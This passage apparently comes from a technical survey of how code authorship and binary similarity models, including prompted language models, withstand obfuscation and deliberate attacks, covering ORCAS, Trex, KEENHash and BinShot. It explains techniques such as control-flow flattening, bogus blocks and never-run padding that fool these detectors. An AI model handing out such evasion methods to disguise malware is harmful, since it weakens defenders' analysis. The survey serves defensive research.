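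The warning had little other effect. Against the profile-based attack, GPT-4o's accuracy moved from 59% to 58% with the simple prompt and from 56% to 56.5% with the detailed one. Gemini's accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points in any test. The study didn't test the warning on unmodified pairs, so it's unclear whether it makes a model treat genuine code as disguised. The warning is easy to add, but it doesn't list which traits survive a disguise, and a model needs that information to follow the advice.

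### Old attacks and familiar programs

None of the attacks in this test targeted GPT-4o or Gemini. Quiring's group aimed its search at the 2015 random forest and DL-CAIS, and the profile-based attack targets no particular model. The hiding figures are therefore a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, and the imitation figures may be low only because the forgeries were built to fool different models.

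*A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) measured how often programs rewritten to fool smaller code models also fooled larger ones. In its authorship test, the rate was between 7% and 42% for Code Llama, StarCoder and StarCoder2. However, the paper describes instructing these models to judge whether two programs do the same thing, so the figures may have little to do with recognizing authors.

The test programs may also have been in the pretraining data. Code Jam solutions have been public for years, and *I Can Find You in Seconds!* acknowledges that this could have inflated its results. A model trained on a contestant's original file might recognize a disguised copy for reasons unrelated to style. LeetCode solutions are public too, so the fine-tuned models could have had an advantage over PbNN, which is trained from scratch.

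To reduce this risk, the researchers ran another experiment on new GitHub files from May to October 2024. They split 500 candidates into groups of up to 12, asked the model to pick the closest match in each group, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. With one sample per candidate, GPT-4o identified the right C++ author for 66% of 300 files. Memorized contest code can't explain that result, but shared topics could have helped, since two files may come from the same project. None of these files were disguised, so the experiment doesn't show whether the resistance seen on Code Jam also holds for unfamiliar code.

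### Newer models

GPT-4o averaged 87% on unmodified pairs, compared with 54% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be cautious about expecting further gains from newer models, though neither tests manipulated human-written code.

*MACAA* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prompted Qwen3-80B-Instruct, a newer open model, directly. On unmodified C++ programs from Code Jam, the model missed 138 of 250 same-author pairs, a 55% miss rate that is within the range of GPT-4o's on disguised code. On programs from GitHub, it missed 219 of 250 same-author pairs in C but only 83 of 235 in Java.

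The group's own system, MACAA, uses five copies of the same model. Four examine layout, words, syntax and programming habits, and the fifth combines their reports, giving less weight to evidence that looks unreliable. This cut the missed pairs to 24 on Code Jam and 73 on GitHub C, but false matches rose from 12 to 31 on Code Jam and from none to 46 on GitHub C. Discounting unreliable evidence might help against a partial imitation, but Ye and colleagues list obfuscated code among the cases where the system's performance is unknown.

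Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex to identify which of two language models had written a short Python program. They then removed the comments and type annotations, replaced local names with placeholders, and standardized the formatting. GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy in distinguishing Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's fell from 76.2% to 57.8%. After these changes, ten of the twelve retested results were statistically no different from guessing.

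A simple classifier trained on the same normalized programs could still tell GPT-5's code from other models' code 93% to 96% of the time, so the programs still contained stylistic cues that the prompted models weren't using. This suggests that prompted models rely on the cues that are easiest to fake. It is only indirect evidence about human authors, since machines wrote all the programs and most were very short.

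One of their results shows how such a cue could mislead an investigator. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It kept choosing the program with a docstring, a short description at the top of a function. A smaller Claude model almost always writes docstrings, but Opus almost never did in this test.

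## How are binary embeddings made to survive obfuscation?

Designers of a binary similarity model can try to make the embedding encode only what a function does, and they usually test whether they have succeeded by obfuscating the code.

Obfuscation is also common in practice. *ORCAS*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one that built FastNorm), cites a 2018 finding that roughly half of Google Play apps with more than 10 million downloads used it to protect against plagiarism and repackaging. Malware authors use the same techniques to avoid detection. These obfuscators don't target any particular model, so they are a milder test than deliberate deception, which Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) study in *Fool Me If You Can*.

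### Three common obfuscations

A compiled function consists of basic blocks, which are runs of consecutive instructions that end in a jump or a return. The function's control-flow graph has a node for each block and an arrow from each block to any block that can run next.

Instruction substitution replaces simple instructions with more complicated equivalents. For example, to add 1 to a number, the program loads −1 into another register and subtracts it. The graph stays the same, but the blocks become longer and contain different instructions.

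Bogus control flow adds blocks that never run. The obfuscator makes a real block depend on a condition that is always true, such as $x(x+1)$ being even for a whole number $x$. The program always continues to the real block, but the graph also contains a path through junk.

Control-flow flattening hides the order of the blocks by placing them side by side under a dispatcher, which works like a `switch` statement. Each block sets a number that determines which block runs next, then jumps back to the dispatcher. The instructions inside the blocks change little, but the original edges between blocks in the control-flow graph disappear.

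An obfuscator can also combine these techniques. Bogus control flow can double the number of nodes and arrows, and flattening can double it again, so a function with 20 blocks might end up with 80.

### Running the code through an optimizer

One way to undo such changes is to normalize the compiled code, much as FastNorm does with source code. *Similarity of Binaries through Re-optimization* (David, Partush and Yahav, 2017) does this for code from different compilers. For example, one compiler might unroll the loop in `strlen`, which measures the length of a string, and use instructions that process many bytes at once, while another might produce a compact loop that checks one byte at a time.

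GitZ, a tool presented at the PLDI conference, translates two binaries into the intermediate language that a compiler uses internally, a step called lifting, and then runs both through the same optimizer. Because an optimizer tends to rewrite equivalent code in the same way, the results should be close to a canonical form that a tool can compare directly. According to the PLDI programme, GitZ can perform millions of comparisons efficiently and finds similar code with high accuracy.

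An optimizer should reverse simple substitutions, since turning "subtract −1" back into "add 1" is routine. Bogus control flow is harder to remove, because the optimizer can delete a junk block only if it can prove that the block never runs, and obfuscators choose conditions that make this difficult to prove. Flattening is hard to undo for a similar reason, since the optimizer would have to work out every value of the dispatcher's number.

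David's group designed the method for ordinary binaries that differ in compiler, optimization level or processor architecture, so its value against obfuscation is an inference from how optimizers work. The optimizer follows fixed rules, so it isn't trained on obfuscated examples.

### Learning from many paths

A model that processes a function's instructions from top to bottom will mix junk blocks with real ones. *Asm2Vec* (Ding, Fung and Charland, 2019) instead takes random walks through the control-flow graph and records the instructions along each one. It also samples sequences that together cover every edge in the graph.

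Asm2Vec then learns a vector for each function with PV-DM, a method designed for text documents. PV-DM predicts a missing word from the words around it and a vector for the whole document. Asm2Vec treats instructions as words and each function as a document. This should help against bogus control flow because some walks miss the junk code, and against flattening because each real block still appears intact between visits to the dispatcher.

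PV-DM learns from raw code, without needing labels showing which plain and obfuscated functions match. Ding's group reported good results (see the table below), but other researchers have had trouble reproducing them.

### Learning from partial runs

Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020) argue in *TREX* that a model that has only processed static code can easily learn to match superficial patterns. They give the example of two instruction sequences that both start by setting the register `eax` to 2. One then computes `eax+4` and the other `eax+eax*2`. Both results are 6, but a model can't determine that from the text unless it has learned what the instructions do.

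Their model, Trex, learns this from micro-traces, which are records of partial runs. An emulator fills the registers and memory with random values and starts the function without running the rest of the program. The emulator skips any jump or call that leads to an invalid address. Each function runs three times with different random values.

Many of the resulting states could never occur in the real program, so the traces are a poor basis for comparing functions directly. For example, two unrelated functions might both reject random input and run similar error-handling code. But each trace still correctly records what most individual instructions do to the values they receive.

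Trex uses the traces only for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict randomly hidden parts of the instructions and values. Predicting the hidden result of an addition, for example, is easier if the model has learned how addition works. Trex then fine-tunes the model on pairs of functions labeled as similar or dissimilar, using only their static code, so an analyst can compare two functions without running them.

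The table shows Precision@1, the share of searches in which the right function comes first. O0 means code compiled without optimization, and O3 is the highest optimization level used. Ding's group reported the Asm2Vec figures.

| Functions compared | Asm2Vec | Trex |
|---|---|---|
| O2 and O3, no obfuscation | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| O0 and O3, no obfuscation | 0.803 | 0.907 |
| Instruction substitution | 0.961 | 0.968 |
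| Bogus control flow | 0.885 | 0.924 |
| Control-flow flattening | 0.844 | 0.930 |
| Combined obfuscations | 0.814 | 0.930 |

The rows without obfuscation are averages over nine software projects, and the other rows are averages over four. On the four shared projects, Asm2Vec scored about 0.83 when comparing functions compiled at optimization levels O0 and O3, and 0.81 for combined obfuscations. Compiler optimizations can evidently disguise a function about as well as an obfuscator can.

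Pei and colleagues report that Trex's advantage on obfuscated code averages 14.3%. That figure is a relative gain and comes from the last row alone (0.930 / 0.814 = 1.143). For single obfuscations, the relative gains range from 0.7% to 10.2%.

The micro-traces seem to help. In a harder test that mixed architectures, optimization levels and obfuscations, removing pretraining lowered the score by 15.7%. Keeping pretraining but leaving out the values recorded while the code ran lowered it by 7.2%. So roughly half of the benefit of pretraining came from those values, and the rest from learning to predict static code.

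The group trained and tested Trex on the same five obfuscations, though it kept each tested project out of pretraining and the test functions out of fine-tuning. Trex did well on ordinary binaries, as the first two rows show. The group didn't train a version without obfuscated data, so we don't know how that data affected those scores.

### Replacing instruction order with a graph

Junk instructions can separate two related instructions by any distance, and a compiler can reorder instructions that don't affect each other. A semantic graph avoids both problems by directly linking instructions that depend on each other, such as one that computes a value and one that uses it, however far apart they are in the file. HermesSim, a model from 2024, uses such a graph, and ORCAS extends the idea.

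ORCAS first uses Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool, to translate a function into P-Code, an intermediate language that looks much the same for different processors. ORCAS then simplifies the operands. For example, it replaces every stack location with the word `stack` but keeps the values of constants. It also keeps the names of standard library functions, which obfuscators normally leave alone because the program needs them to find the library at run time.

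The next step turns each instruction into a small group of nodes, one for the operation and one for each operand. Data edges connect values to the operations that produce or use them. Effect edges preserve instruction order where it matters, such as between a function call and an instruction that reads memory the call may have changed.

ORCAS then adds a node for each basic block, with "contain" edges to the operations inside it. Most earlier graphs connect basic blocks with control-flow edges. ORCAS uses dominance instead, because obfuscators can easily change control-flow edges.

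### What dominance preserves

A block dominates another if every path from the function's entry to the other block goes through it. It post-dominates another if every path from the other block to the function's exit goes through it. Here is a function with four blocks:

```cpp
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 0)        // A
        x = x - 1;    // B
    else
        x = x + 5;    // C
    return 2 * x;     // D
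}
```

Every path begins at A, so A dominates B, C and D. Every path ends at D, so D post-dominates A, B and C. Neither B nor C dominates D, because the program can reach D through the other.

Now suppose that an obfuscator protects B with a bogus condition G and a junk block J. Alternatively, it might flatten the function with a dispatcher S. The arrows in each version are:

```text
Original:      A→B  A→C  B→D  C→D
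Bogus blocks:  A→G  A→C  G→B  G→J  J→B  B→D  C→D
Flattened:     A→S  S→B  S→C  S→D  B→S  C→S
```

Adding the bogus blocks removes the arrow from A to B, but A still dominates B because every path to B starts at A and goes through G. Flattening removes all four original arrows, but A still dominates B, C and D, and D still post-dominates A, B and C.

ORCAS links each block only to its nearest dominator and nearest post-dominator, which gives two trees. In the flattened version, the nearest dominator of B is S, so the link from A to B now takes two steps. The flattened control-flow graph also has a two-step path from A to B, but it has misleading paths too, such as B to S to C, which suggests that both branches could run. The dominator tree has no path from B to C.

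However, flattening doesn't always preserve dominance. Suppose three blocks P, Q and R run in sequence, so that Q dominates R. After flattening, the dispatcher has an edge directly to R. Q no longer dominates R because the graph now contains a path to R that avoids Q, even though the program never takes it. Relations with the entry and exit blocks are preserved best.

Wang and colleagues measured how much bogus control flow and flattening changed the control-flow graphs and dominator trees of about 1,800 functions by counting the edits needed to turn each original graph into the obfuscated one. For functions with up to 50 blocks, the control-flow graphs needed an average of 207 edits and the dominator trees 162. For functions with more than 150 blocks, the averages were 1,084 and 828, or 23.6% fewer edits for the trees.

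That is a modest improvement, and it may partly reflect the smaller size of trees. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, while a control-flow graph usually has more, so a tree has less to edit. Dividing each count by the size of the graph would have made the comparison fairer.

### From the graph to an embedding

A graph neural network turns the finished graph into an embedding. Each node $u$ starts with a list of numbers $h_u$ that represents its label, such as the subtraction in block B. In each round, the node collects a message from its neighbors $v$ and updates its numbers:

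$$m_u = \sum_{v} f(h_u, h_v, e_{v,u}, e_{u,v}), \qquad h_u^{\text{new}} = \text{GRU}(h_u, m_u)$$

Here $e_{v,u}$ and $e_{u,v}$ represent the edges between the two nodes, and $f$ is a small network. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) controls how much old information to keep. After two rounds, information from A can reach B through the dispatcher, so a two-step link is still useful.

ORCAS combines the nodes' numbers into several weighted averages, and a final layer merges these into one embedding for the function. ORCAS compares two functions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

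Training uses pairs of embeddings $p$ and $q$ from different versions of one function, plus an embedding $s$ from another function. The loss for each pair is

$$\max(1 - \cos(p,q) - m,\ 0) + \max(\cos(p,s) - m,\ 0)$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.2, for example, the model incurs no penalty once the matching pair scores above 0.8 and the mismatched pair scores below 0.2. When $p$ comes from plain code and $q$ from obfuscated code, the loss directly trains the model to ignore the obfuscation.

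### How ORCAS performed

Wang and colleagues drew 578 programs from BinKit, a public collection of compiled software. These included ordinary and obfuscated builds for two processor architectures, with and without optimization. For the main test, they compared ordinary and obfuscated functions from four projects, with 100 mismatched pairs for every matching pair.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of reported matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the model finds. The area summarizes both over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing would score about 0.01 here, because one pair in 101 is a match.

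| Model | Instruction substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asm2Vec | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| CRABS-former | 0.708 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| jTrans | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| GMN | 0.533 | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.144 |
| HermesSim | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.764 |
| ORCAS | 0.966 | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.865 |

CRABS-former and jTrans are language models that process instructions in sequence. They performed moderately well on substitution but close to chance when all three obfuscations were combined. GMN, a network that compares control-flow graphs, did slightly better, and the two models that use semantic graphs did much better. The models differ in other ways, but the results fit the argument that data dependence is more stable than instruction order or control flow.

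Asm2Vec's scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.814 in the original paper on combined obfuscations, even allowing for a different measure. Wang's group used another team's implementation. Pei's group had earlier tried a third-party version too, which scored 0.02 instead of 0.814. Either these implementations are faulty or the original result doesn't reproduce.

ORCAS beat HermesSim by 4.3 percentage points on bogus control flow, 4.7 on flattening and 2.3 on substitution. The paper reports a 12.1% lead on all three combined, but the scores in its table differ by 10.1 points, or 13.2% in relative terms. The other three figures match the table exactly as percentage points, so 12.1 is probably a misprint for 10.1.

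To measure how much dominance contributes, the group removed only the dominance and post-dominance edges. The score fell by 4.0% on the combined obfuscations and by 1.6% to 1.7% on each obfuscation alone. The reduced model still outscored HermesSim on the combined obfuscations, so less than half of ORCAS's lead there depends on dominance. The rest must come from other differences, such as the simplified operands or the block nodes.

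The experiment also doesn't show that dominance is better than control flow, because removing the dominance edges leaves the blocks with no direct links to each other. A fairer comparison would replace those edges with control-flow edges and retrain the model.

Finding a function's match among many candidates is harder than judging whether two functions match. When functions could differ in architecture, optimization and obfuscation at once, ORCAS ranked the matching function first in 94.6% of searches among ten candidates but in only 65.3% among 2,000. HermesSim's figures were 90.8% and 55.7%. Among 100 candidates, ORCAS reached 87.8% and Trex 15.4%. Pei's group had reported much better results for Trex on its own data, so a model's score in one study can be a poor guide to its score in another.

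The group also searched for eight known vulnerabilities, using a fully obfuscated copy of each vulnerable function as the query. Each search covered between 18,719 and 57,673 functions, including ten versions of the vulnerable one. For a flaw in the image library OpenJPEG, ORCAS found all ten, which the paper reports as 43% better than HermesSim's result. The query appears to be one of the ten, which would make one match trivial. The group had also turned off function inlining to make the vulnerable functions easier to locate, but real products may use it.

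Like Trex, ORCAS was tested on obfuscations that its data already contained. Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary and obfuscated builds in one dataset and don't say how they split it for training and testing. The results therefore show that a model can learn to recognize functions despite familiar obfuscations, but they are weak evidence that it can do so with a new one. RoPGen's uneven results against different attacks are a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues also report no results for ordinary binaries alone, since even the searches across optimization levels or architectures included obfuscated functions.

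### Matching whole programs

*KEENHash* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares whole programs, which makes obfuscation easier to withstand because a program with hundreds of functions can still be recognizable when the model gets many of them wrong. The three common obfuscations work inside functions, so they normally leave the division into functions intact.

Ghidra first translates each compiled function into code that resembles C. A language model with 410 million parameters then turns that code into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Liu's group trained the model on millions of pairs, each a source function and its decompiled version, so that both would get similar embeddings.

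The group then collected 56 million source functions and sorted their embeddings into about 4.2 million clusters with K-means, which finds a center for each cluster and assigns every function to the nearest one. For a new program, KEENHash finds the nearest center to each of the program's functions, records which clusters occur, and compresses the record to 8 kilobytes.

The similarity of two programs is the number of clusters they share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose a program has 100 functions, each in a different cluster, and obfuscation moves 40 of them to 40 new clusters. The plain and obfuscated versions still share 60 clusters out of 140, for a score of 0.43. An unrelated program of the same size that shares ten clusters would score 10/190, or 0.05.

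Clustering helps because when obfuscation shifts a function's embedding slightly, the nearest cluster center usually stays the same and the shift has no effect. A second version of KEENHash skips the clusters and averages the embeddings, so the small shifts add up. The average gives more weight to functions that are long or contain many strings.

### Obfuscated queries against ordinary programs

Liu's group tested both versions on BinKit. They used about 3,760 obfuscated programs as queries against a repository of about 60,900 ordinary ones, compiled in many ways. For each query, KEENHash returned the 100 most similar programs, and a result counted as correct if it came from the same source program as the query.

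The main measure is mean average precision at 100, or mAP@100. At each position with a correct result, the precision is the share of results up to that point that are correct. If the correct results are at positions 1, 2 and 4, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. mAP@100 is the mean of these averages over all queries. It rewards correct results near the top of the list but doesn't penalize a model for finding few of them, so a single correct result in first place followed by 99 wrong ones would score a perfect 1.

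PSS_O, the strongest earlier method in this test, summarizes the calls between a program's functions and counts the arrows in their control-flow graphs.

| Queries | PSS_O | KEENHash, weighted average | KEENHash, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.727 |
| Instruction substitution | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
| Bogus control flow | 0.373 | 0.735 | 0.821 |
| Flattening | 0.209 | 0.503 | 0.774 |
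| All three combined | 0.123 | 0.273 | 0.707 |
| All obfuscated queries | 0.348 | 0.585 | 0.770 |

Liu and colleagues report that KEENHash beats earlier methods on obfuscated queries by at least 23.66% to 42.21%. These figures are the percentage-point differences between the scores of its two versions (0.5849 and 0.7704) and that of PSS_O (0.3483). The relative gains are 68% and 121%. Both versions also return a larger share of correct programs among the 100 results, with 60% for the cluster version and 50% for the weighted average, against 19% for PSS_O.

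The cluster version scored higher on obfuscated queries than on ordinary ones, but the two sets came from different compilers and included different optimization levels. The first row therefore isn't an exact baseline for the others, and the higher score doesn't mean that obfuscation makes programs easier to recognize. Comparisons among the obfuscated queries are more reliable. Going from substitution to all three obfuscations lowered the weighted average's score by 53 points and the cluster version's by only 7.

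This is better evidence of resistance to unfamiliar obfuscation than the Trex and ORCAS results, because Liu's group mentions no obfuscated programs in the training data. The model may still have been trained on functions compiled from the same source code. BinKit consists of popular GNU packages, and the group collected training functions from the GNU and Linux community. The group excluded the functions used in an earlier matching test but doesn't say that it excluded the rest of BinKit.

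On ordinary programs, the weighted average beat the clusters by 6.4 points on BinKit and by 2.7 points on average across four datasets. The cluster version has trouble with programs that share a lot of code. For example, two standard Linux tools, `cp` and `ln`, had 72% similarity when compiled with the same settings, while `cp` had only 63% similarity to a copy of itself compiled without optimization. The weighted average works better on such programs because it emphasizes the functions most likely to be distinctive. An analyst could store both embeddings and use the clusters only when a program looks obfuscated.

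Clustering also loses some detail when the task is to match individual functions. In a test on 1,926 pairs of ordinary programs, KEENHash reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.765, compared with 0.924 for BinDiffMatch, a commercial tool, but it was about 215 times as fast. For 5.3 billion comparisons, KEENHash took under seven minutes, while BinDiffMatch would take an estimated 56 days.

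KEENHash and Trex both depend on recovering a program's functions. Neither is designed for packed programs, which stay compressed until they run, unless an analyst can unpack them. Liu and colleagues also warn that obfuscation that merges functions could disrupt KEENHash by changing the units it counts.

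## Do binary similarity models hold when someone tries to fool them?

Binary similarity models mostly fail when someone tries to fool them. An attacker can look for changes that mislead a particular model, whereas an obfuscator makes the same kinds of change whatever model the analyst uses. The attacker may also want a specific wrong match, such as matching a malicious function to a harmless library routine. In one test, such attacks often worked against models of eight different designs, including one that random changes rarely misled. Researchers have suggested several defenses but tested few of them.

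### Why surviving obfuscation isn't enough

Tests on obfuscated code measure how often a model still recognizes a function $f$ after a change $T$ from a fixed set:

$$\Pr_{T}\big[sim(f, T(f)) \geq t\big]$$

Here $t$ is the analyst's threshold. Resisting imitation is a different requirement. For an unrelated function $g$, the score has to stay below the threshold under every rewrite $q$ that the attacker could make:

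$$\max_{q}\ sim(q(f), g) < t$$

The first formula is an average, so a few bad changes barely affect it, but a single bad change is enough to violate the second. The first also compares $f$ only with versions of itself, so a model that gave every pair of functions the maximum score would pass the first test perfectly and always fail the second. Researchers normally include mismatched pairs to catch such a model, but nobody has rewritten those pairs to look alike.

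In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) applied the three common obfuscations to a set of functions, then compared each result with its original and with a random other function. The models identified the original little better than chance, but they almost never matched the obfuscated function to the random one. Obfuscation moves a function's embedding away from its old position, but not towards any particular other function. By contrast, a method that copies general features of a chosen function, without querying any model, succeeded more than 30% of the time in almost every test.

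*On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, Tang and colleagues) compared random changes with changes chosen by querying the model. The table gives average success rates in percent for eight models, each searching a pool of 128 functions.

| Changes | Hiding | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| Selected by querying the model | 95.8 | 57.1 |

Random changes hid a function about half the time but rarely produced the wrong match the attacker wanted. A model could therefore look safe from imitation only because nobody had tested it with a stronger attack.

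Of the eight models, BinFinder was the hardest to mislead with random changes, which hid a function only 17.9% of the time, but the easiest to mislead by deliberate imitation. The imitation attack brought every compiled version of the target into BinFinder's top ten results in 82.4% of cases, compared with an average of 39.9% for all eight models.

Binary similarity models that handle one kind of difference may not handle another, even when nobody is trying to fool them. *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for these models, includes functions that do the same thing but come from different source code. It reports performance gaps of up to 30% on its harder datasets and concludes that robustness to low-level differences doesn't carry over to such functions.

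### The size of the search matters

In an earlier study from 2023, Capozzi and colleagues attacked three models. Their best imitation attack succeeded against Gemini 36.6% of the time, GMN 59.7% and SAFE 83.4%. For hiding, the rates were 53.9%, 93.8% and 90.6%, respectively. Gemini and GMN use the control-flow graph, while SAFE reads a function as a sequence of instructions.

The later test of eight models also varied the number of functions in the search. Imitation succeeded 57.1% of the time in a pool of 128, 33.8% in a pool of 512 and 25.3% in a pool of 1,000, because a larger pool contains more functions that can push the target out of the top ten. These functions also push the true match down the list, so hiding became slightly easier. Its success rate rose from 95.8% in the pool of 128 to 98.3% in the pool of 512.

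Real searches can be much larger. Each vulnerability search in the ORCAS study covered at least 18,719 functions, so imitation would probably succeed less often there. But analysts who compare a function with a short list of trusted ones get little of this protection, and those who accept any pair above a threshold get none, because the number of other functions doesn't affect a threshold test.

### What each model reads

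Uhm and colleagues tested six models against eight kinds of rewrite. They produced 9,565 variants from 620 binaries, including standard Linux tools and the web server nginx. The table shows recall (the share of true matches found) before and after two of the rewrites. Block reordering changes the order in which a function's basic blocks appear in the file. In-place changes swap instructions for equivalents, reorder them within a block, or exchange registers.

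| Model | Block reordering | In-place changes |
|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.952 → 0.907 | 0.943 → 0.564 |
| Gemini | 0.905 → 0.857 | 0.886 → 0.554 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.698 → 0.687 | 0.819 → 0.733 |
| SAFE | 0.762 → 0.695 | 0.782 → 0.509 |
| Trex | 0.897 → 0.861 | 0.905 → 0.831 |
| BinShot | 0.972 → 0.036 | 0.953 → 0.271 |

BinShot had the highest recall on unmodified code and the lowest after either rewrite. It is a language model that reads a function's instructions in file order, without the control-flow graph. Moving the blocks changes its input, even though the program still runs them in the same order. Genius and Gemini use the graph, which hardly changes.

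Trex and BinShot are both BERT-family language models, so the type of network can't explain the difference. Uhm's group attributes Trex's resistance to its pretraining on micro-traces. A model trained to recognize that two different instructions both set a register to zero should be less affected when an attacker swaps one for the other.

The results differed greatly under the three common obfuscations. Uhm's group reported that BinShot held up remarkably well, whereas control-flow flattening cut Genius's recall from 0.952 to 0.279 and Gemini's from 0.905 to 0.294. An analyst who tested only with flattening would choose BinShot over Genius, even though Genius does better under block reordering. Each model is weak against rewrites that change the features it uses.

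Uhm and colleagues checked the in-place changes on sample code but didn't formally verify them. If some changes altered what a function does, a lower score for those functions would be correct. Such changes seem unlikely to explain a drop as large as BinShot's.

### False matches

Uhm and colleagues then tried to make BinShot match unrelated functions to ten chosen targets. They added instructions that the processor never executes, so the functions behaved as before. With at most 20 added instructions, the success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 61.1% to 98.3% depending on the target. With a limit of 100, it was at least 98.9% for every target and reached 100% for one. Successful attacks added 14.75 instructions on average.

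This result is for BinShot, and other models may take more effort to fool. When Capozzi and Tang's group attacked Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, imitation succeeded 52.8% of the time with about 145 modified instructions, 27.7% with about 19, and 9.9% with about six. Their attacker also had to get the target into the top ten search results, which is harder than getting it over a threshold.

Uhm's group next tested the other five models on the functions forged for BinShot. On average over the ten targets, Trex wrongly matched 14% of the forged pairs, Asm2Vec 10%, and Genius, Gemini and SAFE between 3% and 4%. Trex had the highest rate of the five, although it was among the models least affected by block reordering and in-place changes. The group reports no baseline for these pairs, so some of the errors may not be due to the forgery.

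Forgeries made for one model also rarely fooled another in the eight-model test. Their success rate on other models averaged between 8% and 11%, little more than the 7.5% for random changes. An analyst could therefore require a second model of a different design to confirm each match, though none of these studies measured how much that would help. This would have the same drawbacks as with authorship models, and it would help less against imitations that copy general features instead of targeting a particular model.

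### Removing code that never runs

The forgeries against BinShot relied on instructions that never run, so deleting those instructions before comparison would undo the attack. None of these studies tested this defense against deliberate false matches. The closest evidence comes from plagiarism detection in source code, where normalization almost completely reversed the insertion of useless statements in Java programs but only partly in C++ programs.

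A cleaning step may have helped in 2023. Capozzi and colleagues did not try to hide their added code from such a step, and they say that attackers should be wary of one. Their success rates therefore apply to models that process everything in the file, including code that a good optimizer might have deleted.

The main drawback is the time it takes to analyze every function, and Sauger and colleagues report that normalization and deobfuscation require a lot of computation. An overly aggressive tool could also delete important code that rarely runs, such as an error handler. An attacker's obvious response is to make it hard to prove that the added code never runs, as bogus control flow already does.

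An attacker could also add instructions that do run but cancel one another out. Uhm's group tested whether such sequences could hide functions, using at most 100 bytes each. Recall fell sharply for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot, moderately for Trex, and very little for Genius and Gemini. An optimizer could remove the simplest sequences, but not necessarily all of them.

### Ignoring the order of blocks

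A model that represents a function as a graph doesn't need the position of each block in the file. In the table above, reordering blocks lowered recall by less than 0.05 for Genius and Gemini, which use graphs, and by 0.936 for BinShot. The models differ in other ways, but the gap is so large that the graph is very likely the main reason.

The drawback is that the model now depends on the graph itself, so an attacker would naturally change the graph instead of the order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, studied 11 models and found that most relied heavily on the control-flow graph. When they altered the graph but kept the function's behaviour, most of the models made mistakes.

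Wang's group traced part of this reliance to the training data, which contained no pairs of different functions with identical graphs. A model trained on such data never learns that functions with the same graph can do different things. The group therefore generated such pairs, along with versions of the same function with different graphs, and added them to the training set. This improved the rate at which a search ranked the right function first by up to 12.7%, and the F1 score by up to 27.2%.

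These are the best results among the 11 models, and they measure accuracy, not resistance to an attacker who searches for new weaknesses. Still, they suggest that a model may gain some protection without losing accuracy, though this requires generating the extra pairs and training on them. An attacker could respond by imitating the instructions inside the blocks, which this training doesn't address.

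### Reading the whole function

Four of the six models in Uhm's study have a fixed limit on input length. BinShot reads 256 instructions, SAFE reads 512, and Asm2Vec takes 500 from its random walks. Trex reads 250 tokens, which is fewer than 250 instructions because it splits each instruction into parts. Code added near the start of a function can therefore push the real code past the limit, where the model doesn't read it.

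The average of 14.75 added instructions may hide an effect of this kind. The forged functions also contained padding (instructions that do nothing), which the average doesn't appear to include. In one published example, the padding takes up about 650 bytes. If the padding reaches BinShot, it could fill much or all of the model's input. If a cleaning step removes the padding first, the input limit probably matters little here, because 15 instructions take up only 6% of the space.

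None of these studies compared the same model with and without the limit. Genius and Gemini have no limit, and self-cancelling instructions hardly affected them, but their use of the graph explains that at least as well. Removing the limit from a language model would also take much more computation for long inputs. In a standard transformer, the network design behind BERT, doubling the input length quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens.

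A limit on how much a model reads also restricts the attacker, as Uhm and colleagues point out, because anything added beyond the limit has no effect. Without a limit, the attacker can add as much as the program can hold, and larger changes succeeded more often in the eight-model study. Removing the limit would stop an attacker from pushing real code out of the model's input, but the attacker could still obscure that code with added material.

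### Adversarial training

Researchers have measured adversarial training more directly than the other defenses, with mixed results. *FuncFooler* (2022) reports an early experiment in which Asm2Vec, under a hiding attack, still placed 8.3% of functions in its top five results on one set of programs and 3.4% on another. Adding attacked functions to the training set raised these figures to 15.1% and 13.8%. The paper concludes that substantially better robustness will need new models and training methods.

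Sauger's group tried adversarial training against imitation. They rewrote 5,000 functions from the training data to resemble randomly chosen targets, then trained three existing models for five more passes on half rewritten and half ordinary functions. They counted an imitation as successful if the target appeared in the top ten and the original didn't. AUC is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a mismatched one (0.5 for guessing).

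| Model | Change in successful imitations (percentage points) | Change in originals found (percentage points) | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | −34 | +10 | −0.08 |
| HermesSim | −8 | +61 | −0.28 |
| Zeek | −24 | +3 | −0.56 |

GMN became considerably harder to fool and lost only a little performance. Zeek was also fooled less often, but only because it had become nearly useless.

HermesSim is harder to judge. After the training, it found the original far more often (the paper's text gives 52 points instead of 61), which would help an analyst who reads the top ten results. But about a quarter of the imitations still succeeded, and the drop in AUC is large.

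The caption describes the AUC changes as relative to each model's performance under attack, but the attack had already lowered AUC to about 0.5, so a further fall of 0.56 would put Zeek below zero, which is impossible. The drops more likely refer to performance on unmodified functions, and in that case they show how much the training reduced it.

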